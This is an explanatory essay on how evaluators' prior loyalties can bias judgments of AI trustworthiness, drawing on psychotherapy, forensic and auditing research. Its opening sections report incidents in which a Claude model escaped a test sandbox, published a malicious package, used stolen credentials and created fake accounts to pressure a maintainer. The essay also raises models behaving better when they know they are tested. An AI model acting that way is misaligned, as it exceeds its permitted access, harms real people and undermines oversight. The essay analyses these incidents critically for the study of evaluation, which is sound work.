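# How evaluators' prior loyalties bias judgments about whether an AI is trustworthy

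## What evaluator allegiance is and who judges AI systems

Evaluator allegiance is a preference for or against something that a person holds before judging it. It matters for AI because the people who assess whether an AI system is safe or honest often have some tie to the company that built it, a competitor, a movement with views about AI, or the system itself. Psychotherapy researchers noticed the same problem decades ago in their own field, where investigators who favour a therapy tend to report better results for it.

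In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a transcript of a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It registered an account with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security vendor's database. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that all of this was a simulation.

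Suppose two evaluators read the transcript. Ruth used to work with some of the people who trained the model and still has dinner with them. Omar knows nobody at the company. Both get the facts right, but they judge the model differently. Ruth concludes that the model believed its instructions, so whoever set up the exercise is at fault. Omar concludes that the model had plenty of evidence that the targets were real and dismissed it to finish the task.

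Ruth's dinners may explain her reading, but her verdict alone doesn't show that they do. Anthropic has held both views. In July 2026 it described this incident and two similar ones as closer to operational failures. In September, after more analysis, it called the models' behaviour misaligned (out of line with what their makers intend) and conceded that it should not have inferred so much about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The company had the same stake in its model in both months. The July verdict alone doesn't show whether the company chose the more comfortable reading or was hasty, as it said.

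### Allegiance, conflict, effect and bias

The term "allegiance" comes from clinical research. *The D*Phase-study*, the protocol of a trial comparing two psychotherapies, describes it as a principal investigator's loyalty to a specific treatment method. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* describes it as a therapist's personal belief that a particular treatment works and works better than others. AI needs a wider definition, in which **allegiance** is an evaluator's prior preference for or against the thing judged, from any source, such as money, work, friendship, belief or attachment. Ruth has an allegiance, and so does a campaigner who has spent five years arguing that no company should build such systems. An engineer who left the developer on bad terms might have one too.

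*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas to the point where objectivity suffers, and warns against treating it as a deliberate attempt to skew results.

A **conflict of interest** is a circumstance, such as payment or a job offer, that could sway a judgment, whether or not it does. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and added that pooled or government funding would be better. The agreement created a conflict of interest before any Accenture evaluator had judged anything. Conflicts can also arise without cash. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, takes no funding from AI companies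 but does use "significant free tokens", which give it free use of AI models. An evaluator in that position has something to lose, though it may still judge fairly.

An evaluator can also be biased without a financial conflict. Ruth owns no shares in the developer and takes no fee from it, so she would pass a form that covers only money. But her judgment is biased if her friendships lead her to read doubtful passages kindly.

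The two remaining terms are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about allegiance depends on the difference between them. An **allegiance effect** is a statistical association between evaluators' allegiance and the results they report, whether or not allegiance caused those results. **Allegiance bias** is the part of that association that arises because allegiance distorts the evaluation.

A hypothetical example shows how an allegiance effect differs from bias. Suppose there are 40 published reviews of AI systems, 20 by evaluators with friendly ties to the developer and 20 by evaluators without. Of the friendly evaluators, 15 conclude that the risk is low, compared with 10 of the others. That gap of five is an allegiance effect. Now suppose the developer tends to give friendly evaluators access to its safer systems, and a neutral panel given the same evidence as those evaluators would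 have found low risk in 13 of their 20 cases. The difference in systems then accounts for three of the five extra favourable verdicts, and the evaluators' bias accounts for the other two. In practice nobody has the panel's verdicts, so the bias is hard to measure even though the allegiance effect is fairly easy to measure.

Allegiance can also distort an evaluation before anyone writes a conclusion. The *systematic appraisal* lists several ways this can happen in therapy trials, including poor training of the therapists and failure to publish null findings. An AI evaluator could similarly put less effort into drawing out a favoured system's dangerous abilities, or leave a test that reflects badly on it out of the report. Allegiance can distort judgment in the other direction too, when an evaluator who is anxious about looking soft marks a friend's system down.

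### From measurements to a verdict

An AI evaluation produces measurements, such as how often a model did something; an interpretation of what those measurements mean; and a **verdict**, which is the conclusion the evaluator publishes about the system, such as "risk is low". Allegiance can affect some of these more than others.

A second incident with Claude Mythos 5 gives an example of each. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the model's hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or about 21 percent. That figure is a measurement. Someone first had to decide what the exercise permitted, but two careful people applying the same rules would probably get similar counts.

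It is much harder to say what the nine runs show about the model. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that the maintainer was a person. Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses on the same day in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed on why newer models behaved better. The candidate explanations were improved training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. The difference matters because only improved training gives much reason to expect the better behaviour to last outside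 a test.

Both organisations had a stake in that question, even though AISI is a government body and sells nothing. Anthropic built the model, so it would receive less blame if readers faulted the test set-up. AISI ran the test and had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, so it would benefit if readers faulted the model instead. There is no evidence that either organisation skewed its analysis.

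An evaluator can agree with a company's overall verdict and still disagree with it on important details. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's claims about the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the verdict would have missed the second point, which may be more useful for deciding how closely to watch the next model.

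A score on a test with known answers leaves less room for allegiance to affect the result. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, a program can check whether the model retrieved the hidden string. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but open-ended answers need a rubric, a written guide to what a right answer must contain. AISI has language models apply the rubrics and calibrates them against scores from human experts. Even simple tests involve decisions about effort, because a model may look weaker than it is if the evaluator spends too little time on prompts and tools that bring out its abilities. Such a decision is a **choice point**, meaning one that could reasonably go more than one way and can change the verdict.

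A judgment that an AI system is trustworthy can't be checked against an answer key. It is a claim about how the system is disposed to behave, including in situations nobody has tested, and the evaluator has to infer it from a limited sample of conduct. Anthropic's September assessment shows how many steps that takes. To find out whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, the researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behavior; only unambiguous evidence made it stand down. The researchers also showed individual tool outputs, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. This is good evidence that the model's reasoning was biased. Yet when the company rated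 each model's conduct on a chart running from red to green, it labelled the ratings a subjective assessment, which seems right, since no experiment determines whether a given pattern deserves orange or yellow.

The science is also not yet advanced enough to give evaluators a ready answer about whether an AI system is trustworthy. In *Early lessons*, written before AISI took its present name in February 2025, the institute judged the field too young to certify that a system is safe. In September 2026, Anthropic still called it an open research problem to build tests that give a representative picture of how a system will behave in use.

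### Who does the judging

The **developer**, the company that builds the system, usually judges it first. Its staff have the fullest view of the system but also the most obvious ties to the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework".

Outside evaluators under contract work on terms agreed with the developer, which may or may not include a fee. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claims on METR's behalf. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but made no redactions.

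An **embedded evaluator** is an outsider who works inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training and talk directly to staff. The role is new, and most of the agreements date from autumn 2026, including one that puts Apollo Research's six-person team inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI's version falls short of employee-level access.

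Government institutes such as AISI test AI systems so that states can form their own view of the risks. These institutes differ a good deal in what they control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint tests by an international network of them and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's institute contributed annotation and later task design.

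Most academics are not paid by the developer, but they often depend on it for access to models or computing credits. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that this kind of dependence puts pressure on researchers even when nobody censors them.

An **AI judge** is a language model that grades the outputs or conduct of AI systems. When Anthropic searched its records for further incidents, it had Claude review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, so a Claude model was checking the conduct of other Claude models. The counterpart to allegiance in AI judges is **self-preference**, a tendency to rate outputs from themselves or their model family higher than other judges do.

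Independence matters, but an independent evaluator can still have an allegiance. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as evaluation in which evaluators can use their own judgment and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or infrastructure provider. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. At a minimum, developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. These conditions address outside pressure. Ruth could meet them all and still be fond of the people whose work she is judging, and the campaigner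 could meet them all and still have made up his mind in advance.

### The statistics of allegiance

Studies of allegiance report their results using a few standard measures, and the 40 invented reviews can show how most of these measures work.

The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Among the friendly reviewers, 15 found low risk and 5 did not, so the odds are 15/5, or 3. Among the others, the odds are 10/10, or 1. The **odds ratio** is the first figure divided by the second, or 3. A value of 1 would mean no association. Friendly reviewers were one and a half times as likely to find low risk (75 percent against 50 percent), even though the odds ratio is 3.

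A **correlation**, written *r*, expresses how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear association) to 1. If one codes each reviewer as 1 for friendly and 0 for not, and each verdict as 1 for low risk and 0 for anything else, the correlation in the 40 reviews is

r = (15 × 10 − 5 × 10) / √(20 × 20 × 25 × 15) ≈ 0.26

where the numbers under the root are the totals for friendly reviewers, other reviewers, low-risk verdicts and remaining verdicts. Squaring a correlation gives the **variance explained**, the share of the differences among results that goes along with differences in allegiance. Here it is 0.26², or about 7 percent. That does not mean that 7 percent of each verdict is bias, or that allegiance caused any of it.

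A writer can correctly summarize the same 40 reviews as "triple the odds", which sounds alarming, or "7 percent of the variance", which sounds negligible. Writers with an allegiance of their own can therefore choose the figure that supports it.

When results are scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often use the **standardised mean difference**, usually written *d*. It is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If friendly reviewers give a system 70 points out of 100 on average, the others give 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* = (70 − 65)/10 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average friendly reviewer rates the system higher than about 69 percent of the others do. In therapy trials, the two groups are usually patients receiving rival treatments, and the scores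 measure their symptoms.

These figures are estimates from limited data, and a **confidence interval** shows how uncertain they are. The method for computing a 95 percent interval would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study, on average. For the odds ratio of 3, a standard approximation gives an interval from about 0.8 to 11.4. Because that range includes 1, the 40 reviews are compatible with no association, but also with a very large one. With 400 reviews in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to roughly 2.0 to 4.6. That would be fairly solid evidence of an allegiance effect, but it wouldn't show how much of the effect was bias.

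## What psychotherapy research found about investigators' allegiance

In 1975 the psychotherapy researcher Luborsky suggested that investigators who believe in one treatment might unintentionally distort a comparison of treatments. Maddox and Berle (2024), in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, trace the study of allegiance to that suggestion. Researchers have since published more than 30 meta-analyses on allegiance, each pooling the results of many earlier studies. Most of those earlier studies are randomised trials, in which investigators randomly assign patients to different therapies, or to either a therapy or a waiting list, and compare their symptoms afterwards. Often an investigator invented one of the therapies or trained the people who deliver it.

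### Measuring a preference

Investigators seldom declare an allegiance. In one survey that Maddox and Berle cite, 793 of 1,198 trials had an author with an allegiance, and only 25 of those disclosed it. Most researchers therefore infer allegiance from the published report, a method they call reprint analysis.

The scale that Maddox and Berle used has seven items. A therapy gains a point if an author developed it or argues for it, and another if those authors also supervised the therapists, gave them extensive training or treated patients themselves. It gains another point if its therapists had more training than the rival's, and another if its patients had more contact time. It loses a point if its supervisor is not a recognised expert, another if the investigators cut or reordered its manual in a harmful way, and another if they barred its therapists from doing what any reasonable therapist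 would do. The raters then subtract one therapy's score from the other. If a therapy's inventor supervised its therapists and gave them extra training, and the rival had no such advantages, the two therapies would score 3 and 0.

Several of these items describe how the investigators ran the trial, and would bias the comparison whatever the investigators believed. Any correlation between a score that includes them and the results therefore partly reflects unequal training. *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* notes that some other definitions even count running a trial whose results favour the new therapy as evidence of allegiance. This is a worse problem, because allegiance then predicts favourable results by definition.

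Another difficulty, which Leykin and DeRubeis raised in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (2009), is that authors often write up a trial after seeing its results. An author whose therapy has just done better may write about it more warmly, and a rater would then mistake an effect of the result for its cause. Maddox and Berle describe a 1985 check that compared the allegiance visible in researchers' current papers with the allegiance in their earlier ones and found no significant difference. This is evidence against sudden changes in allegiance, but results from before the earlier papers could still have shaped the preference.

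*The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999) supplemented the usual reading of reprints with ratings by colleagues who knew the researcher well and ratings by the researchers themselves. These two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. At a correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would call moderate, either rating would account for just a quarter of the variation in the other. Maddox and Berle consider reprint analysis the most valid method. They doubt that interviews reveal much, because people may not notice their own bias or may not want to admit it. Raters do tend to agree when they read the same reports. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, two raters agreed on 216 of 240 trials. But this shows only that they interpreted the reports similarly, and the reports may not accurately reflect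 what the investigators believed.

### The size of the association

Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 comparisons of treatments, using three measures of the investigators' allegiance. Each measure correlated with the results of the comparisons, and together the three explained 69 percent of the variance in those results. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83, which is very high for research on people.

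Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013) found a much lower figure in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*. They combined 30 meta-analyses, correcting for trials that appeared in more than one, and found a mean correlation of 0.262, which explains about 7 percent of the variance (0.262² ≈ 0.069). An association of that strength can still matter, and it is about as strong as the one in the 40 invented reviews.

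Why is one figure ten times the other? Part of the answer could be that three measures fit a small set of results better than they would fit a large one. By luck alone, three unrelated measures would explain about 11 percent of the variance in 29 results. The usual correction, which assumes that the three measures entered the analysis separately, gives

1 − (1 − 0.69) × 28/25 ≈ 0.65

so this accounts for only a few points of the gap.

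Better measurement is a more promising explanation, since three imperfect ratings together should track a person's real allegiance more closely than one does. But a single rating would have to be very inaccurate to explain the difference. If the true correlation between allegiance and results were 0.83, a single rating would produce a correlation of 0.262 only if it correlated with real allegiance at about 0.32. Munder and colleagues also found that the association did not depend much on how researchers had measured allegiance.

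The trials' results may also have influenced the allegiance ratings given by colleagues and by the researchers themselves. Luborsky and colleagues were reviewing completed studies, so someone rating a colleague's devotion to a therapy could already have known that the colleague's trial had favoured it. That would raise the 69 percent even if the trials were unbiased.

The percentage of variance that allegiance explains also depends on how much variance there is to explain. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a 2025 meta-analysis of humanistic therapies, found that allegiance was associated with a shift of 0.18 standard deviations in patients' symptoms at the end of treatment and explained about 7 percent of the variation between studies. At follow-up some months later, the shift was similar, at 0.21 standard deviations, but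 allegiance explained about 71 percent of the variation, presumably because there was much less of it. Quoting only the 71 percent would badly mislead readers about how far allegiance moved the results.

The 7 percent figure is the safer general estimate because it rests on many more studies, and the results of the 30 meta-analyses were fairly consistent. The 69 percent figure comes from one small set of comparisons.

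The *systematic appraisal* measured the association differently. It covered 240 randomised trials from 30 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database, a collection of medical reviews. Most of the trials compared a therapy with a waiting list, usual care or something similar. The researchers called a trial allegiant if one of its authors had developed the therapy or had trained or supervised the therapists. They divided the odds ratio in the allegiant trials by the odds ratio in the others and got an average of 1.31, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.66. At that average, a therapy with an odds ratio of 2 in the other trials would have an odds ratio of about 2.6 in the allegiant ones.

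The *systematic appraisal* describes this as an inflation of about 30 percent in the size of the effect, a figure that is easy to misread because it applies to the odds ratio. On the scale of standardised mean differences, 1.31 is equivalent to about 0.15 standard deviations, a modest shift. Allegiant trials had better results in 18 of the 30 meta-analyses and worse results in 12.

The effect also did not appear clearly in trials of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The ratio for CBT was 1.07, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.34. It was 1.44 for supportive therapy and counselling and 2.35 for the remaining therapies, but those two figures together rest on only eight meta-analyses. The researchers suggest that CBT investigators have become more experienced and design better trials. Maddox and Berle cite older work that fits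 this idea. It found that allegiance predicted about half of the variation in results in trials of cognitive therapy for depression before 1987, but had no strong effect in later trials.

Another possibility is that, because CBT is so widespread, many authors whom the raters classed as unattached had trained with its developers or favoured it. The comparison would then have been between strong and mild supporters. The interval for CBT also includes 1.31, so these trials don't establish that CBT is an exception.

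### Do investigators simply prefer what works?

If therapy A really is better than therapy B, observant investigators would notice and come to prefer A, and their trials would favour A because it is better. The trials would then show an allegiance effect without any allegiance bias. Psychotherapy researchers call this the **true efficacy hypothesis**. Some of them warn that adjusting results for allegiance would lead to wrong conclusions, because it would remove a real difference between treatments.

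Skill could also produce an allegiance effect. People who develop a psychological test know it intimately, so they may use it more accurately and design better studies of it. Lilienfeld and Jones (2008) make this point about tests in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, but it applies to therapies too. They suggest "investigator effect" as a more neutral name, since "allegiance" implies an explanation that nobody has established.

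Skill is hard to classify as either effect or bias. An investigator who loves a therapy may teach it very well, and the patients who receive it may actually recover faster. But if the rival therapy had an indifferent teacher, the trial's conclusion about the therapies is still wrong, because the trial compared their teachers.

Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested the true efficacy hypothesis. They looked only at trials comparing versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that were understood to work equally well. If investigators simply prefer what works, their preferences should not predict the results of these trials. Across 29 comparisons from 20 studies, allegiance explained 12 percent of the variance in the results, equivalent to a correlation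 of about 0.35.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the true efficacy hypothesis, but only if the versions really are equal. Researchers know that only from trials, some of which may be biased. Two therapies can also be equal on average while one suits the patients in a particular clinic better, and an investigator who works there may know it.

The caution from Leykin and DeRubeis also applies here, because Munder and colleagues measured allegiance from the research reports. Even when two therapies are equally effective, chance will make one look better in any given trial. If the investigators then wrote more favourably about that therapy, allegiance and results would correlate even though no preference had influenced the results. The 1985 check makes this less likely, but measuring allegiance before each trial began would have been much more convincing. The test also can't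 separate bias from skill, since investigators may deliver the therapy they prefer better even if it is no better than the other.

*Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), an earlier meta-analysis by some of the same researchers, used 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD to test whether the trials' methodological weaknesses could explain the association between allegiance and results. The association was stronger where the methods were poor. What the researchers call conceptual quality, roughly whether a treatment has a serious psychological basis, also explained part of the association. Allegiant investigators tended to compare their preferred treatment with one that had a weaker basis, and the preferred treatment did better.

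Allegiance can plausibly bias a trial by leading investigators to compare their favored therapy with a weak alternative, which a reader can often spot in the published report. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* adds that an investigator's enthusiasm may leave therapists more committed to one treatment than to the other. But investigators weren't randomly assigned to good or bad methods. Careful investigators may differ from careless ones in other ways, such as working in better-funded clinics or on more mature therapies, and the 2011 analysis can't rule out that these differences produced the pattern.

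The *systematic appraisal* supports the 2011 result only in part. It found no clear link between the allegiance effect and the general quality of trials, but it did find one with treatment integrity, meaning whether investigators checked that therapists delivered the therapy as intended. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.99 where they had checked and 1.54 where they hadn't. The lower figure comes from only nine meta-analyses, so its interval is wide, but in a further analysis integrity was also the only factor that helped explain why the effect varied.

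General quality ratings may miss much of allegiance's effect, because some of it doesn't show in the report. Lilienfeld and Jones describe how investigators look for errors in their data after a disappointing result but not after a hoped-for one. Even if every correction were legitimate, the results would still drift towards what the investigator wanted. They also cite a study of medical trials in which about a fifth of the measured outcomes were left out of the published reports. Those missing outcomes were about twice as likely to be statistically non-significant as significant.

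Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, took a different approach to the question of cause, using 19 pairs of trials. Both trials in a pair compared the same two therapies for the same disorder, but their investigators had opposite allegiances. If one therapy is better, both teams should tend to find that it is. Zimmerman and Marcus counted 10 of the 19 pairs as fitting allegiance bias, because either each team found its own therapy superior or one team did and the other found a tie.

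How many would fit if allegiance made no difference? Suppose that each trial in a pair has the same chance *a* of favouring one therapy, *b* of favouring the other and *t* of a tie. The chance that the pair fits the bias pattern is then

*ab* + *at* + *bt*

which can never exceed one third, the value it takes when all three outcomes are equally likely. At most about six of the 19 pairs should fit, and ten is clearly more than that. Even in the case most favourable to coincidence, chance would produce ten or more fitting pairs only about 6 percent of the time. The assumption of equal chances is generous, though, because the trials in a pair may have treated different patients or used different versions of a therapy.

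The closeness of the match seems to matter. In Zimmerman (2021), *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, the dissertation behind the study, five of the seven strongly matched pairs fitted the bias pattern, compared with five of the 12 weakly matched pairs. A real difference between therapies best explained a minority of the pairs. Zimmerman also rated allegiance from a web search instead of the trial reports, which avoids some of the trouble with reprints, although a web page can also postdate a trial.

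Together, these tests make it hard to maintain that investigators' preferences merely reflect which treatments work better, but none of them measures the size of the bias. Allegiance bias is also not inevitable. Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011), in *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*, ran a trial of treatments for binge eating with investigators of differing allegiances, and the treatments performed much the same at each site.

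### Therapies where the effect is weak or missing

Maddox and Berle found no evidence of allegiance bias in trials of cognitive processing therapy, a structured treatment for PTSD. In the 17 of their 20 trials that compared the therapy with another active treatment, each extra point of allegiance was associated with an extra 0.07 standard deviations of benefit, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.19. They suggest that the therapy's detailed manual may protect against allegiance bias.

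I think they go too far in adding that the result gives confidence that the benefit comes from the therapy itself.

On average, the investigators in these trials favored cognitive processing therapy by 0.88 points, and the therapy outperformed its rivals by 0.25 standard deviations. If each point of allegiance added 0.07 standard deviations, allegiance would account for about 0.06 of that advantage. At the top of the interval, it would account for about 0.17, or two thirds. The trials are compatible with no allegiance effect, and also with one large enough to change how a reader sees the therapy. Maddox and Berle acknowledge that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none.

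The 2025 meta-analysis of humanistic therapies, which rely on an empathic relationship and the patient's own experience, is another supposedly negative result. It re-examined 50 studies from an official German evaluation. In most of them, the investigators had no allegiance to the humanistic therapy, which often served as the control. Allegiance made a statistically significant difference in two of five comparisons, and the researchers concluded that it mattered less than they had expected. The table gives the size of the gap between humanistic and other therapies in standard deviations, regardless of direction.

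| Outcome | Studies | Gap where investigators had an allegiance against humanistic therapy | Gap in the other studies | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms at end of treatment | 47 | 0.32 | 0.13 | No |
| Symptoms at follow-up | 30 | 0.37 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Interpersonal problems | 9 | 0.50 | 0.02 | Yes |
| General functioning | 12 | 0.28 | 0.06 | No |
| Quality of life | 8 | 0.38 | 0.10 | No |

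The gap was smaller in all five rows when investigators had no clear allegiance against humanistic therapy. That looks more like an effect that is hard to detect with few studies than like no effect. But the rows overlap because many studies measured several outcomes, and the researchers tested so many factors that some significant results could be luck. They also point out that the German evaluation had fairly high methodological standards, which may have reduced the effect of allegiance.

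In *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, Goldberg and Tucker reanalysed 60 comparisons involving 5,627 people. Mindfulness treatments beat other treatments by a small margin of 0.13, and by more where the investigators favoured mindfulness. Where allegiance was absent or balanced, there was no evidence that mindfulness was superior. Because the overall advantage was so small, a modest allegiance effect was enough to determine whether mindfulness appeared superior.

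### The allegiance of the people who study allegiance

Researchers can also have an allegiance to the idea that allegiance bias exists. Munder and colleagues checked for this in their overview of 30 meta-analyses and found that the meta-analysts' belief in allegiance bias was related to the size of the association they reported. According to the blog post *allegiance effects* (2016), those who believed in the bias were more likely to find evidence of it.

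The belief has prominent supporters. The *systematic appraisal* rated trials on a scale that the psychotherapy researcher Bruce Wampold and his colleagues had proposed, and Wampold also co-wrote the 2012 test on trauma-focused therapies. National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance* describes him as a champion of the view that all psychotherapies work through the same common factors and that allegiance explains any differences between them. Someone who holds that view has a reason to hope that allegiance effects are large.

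The tendency of believers in allegiance bias to find larger effects is itself an allegiance effect, so a sceptic can't use it to dismiss allegiance effects altogether. It also has the same rival explanation as other allegiance effects. Believers may distort their meta-analyses, or some researchers may have come to believe in allegiance bias because they had studied therapies where it was strong. An overview by a team that doubts the bias would help to decide between these explanations, but in 2016 the blogger was still waiting for one.

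## Whether loyalty causes bias, and whether the finding carries over to AI

Nobody assigned the psychotherapy investigators their preferences, so skill, experience or the therapies themselves could explain part of what they found. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning loyalties at random. If two groups differ only in whom they think they are working for, and their judgments of the same evidence differ by more than chance would explain, the loyalty caused the difference.

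### Forensic experts with an assigned side

Some US states can keep a sex offender confined after his prison sentence ends if experts judge him likely to reoffend. The prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists to score the risk. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes field studies in which opposing experts scored the same offender with the same instrument, and each tended to favour the side paying them. This may be because lawyers pick experts who already lean their way. To rule that out, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) used a made-up consulting job.

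According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 psychologists and psychiatrists from 15 states accepted free training on two risk instruments and agreed to score case files for pay afterwards. Three weeks later, 108 came back. A retired lawyer told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, gave them a 15-minute talk and left. The blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) adds that he made mildly partisan remarks and hinted at future work. When he claimed to work for the defence, for instance, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk. The experts earned $400 for scoring up to four files, which were the same for everyone. The researchers discarded the scores of four experts who saw through the deception.

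The prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did on the 40-point Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). The largest standardised difference in the study was 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80 percent of the defence's experts.

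The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, since a court usually hears one from each side. In 29 percent of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Pacific Standard reports that ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent of pairs. A difference of six points can move an offender across 30, the usual threshold for concern.

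The experts on each side still disagreed widely among themselves. In one case, according to the blog post, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34, so who hired an expert would be a poor guide to that expert's score. The researchers looked for traits that distinguished the experts who were swayed and found none, but they could rule out a handful of grossly biased people as the cause.

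This experiment is strong evidence that allegiance can bias trained professionals using standard instruments. It doesn't show which factor caused the bias, because the lawyer's remarks, the fee, the hope of more work and the sense of being on a team were all present at once. The experiment also had no group working for a neutral party, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

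Experts' existing views can also influence which side they agree to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Most would work for any client, 18 would refuse only the prosecution, and none would refuse only the defence. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the psychologists who would accept any client. In real cases, then, an expert may favour one side before being hired, and working for that side may strengthen the bias.

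Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) randomly told 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court had retained them. All assessed the same allegation of child abuse. Those working for the victim's side rated its credibility at about 27 out of 100 on average and those working for the defence at about 20, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The two groups also differed in which evidence they called most compelling, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.047). Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier research teams that tried to induce allegiance with the same materials, only one of which succeeded.

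An experiment by McAuliff and Arter (2016) also found that allegiance affected the choice of evidence more clearly than the ratings. They asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old, and varied both the side that had retained the expert and how leading the questions were. When the questions were highly leading, the client made no clear difference. When the interview was sounder, prosecution experts planned to testify more about its strengths and defence experts more about its weaknesses. Their ratings of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality did not depend significantly on who had retained them. (The summary of this experiment, Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, has a title that gets the result nearly backwards.)

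### Auditors and agents

Auditors are a closer match for AI evaluators in that the company they judge usually hires them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent, a standardised difference of about 0.37.

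The effect is modest, but the intervention was only a line of text about a hypothetical client. The auditors also had reasons to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Two further experiments tested whether people who take a client's side come to believe what they say for the client. Each used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients on its value, then gave the experimenters an estimate that the clients never saw. In the first of these experiments, agents could earn a bonus if that estimate came close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on.

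Even then, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents who had only been bargaining on the client's behalf should have stopped favoring the client at that point. The gap did not depend significantly on whether the agents received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business. In the second experiment, every agent received a flat $9, and the gap was still about $5 million.

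Loyalty can therefore bias private belief even when it brings no financial reward. The finding about pay is weaker because each payment scheme covered fewer than 20 agents and involved a few dollars. It is little evidence of how a contract that keeps an evaluation firm in business would affect the firm's judgment. The agents had also argued for a side before giving their private estimates, which an AI evaluator may never do.

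### Drug trials and bond ratings

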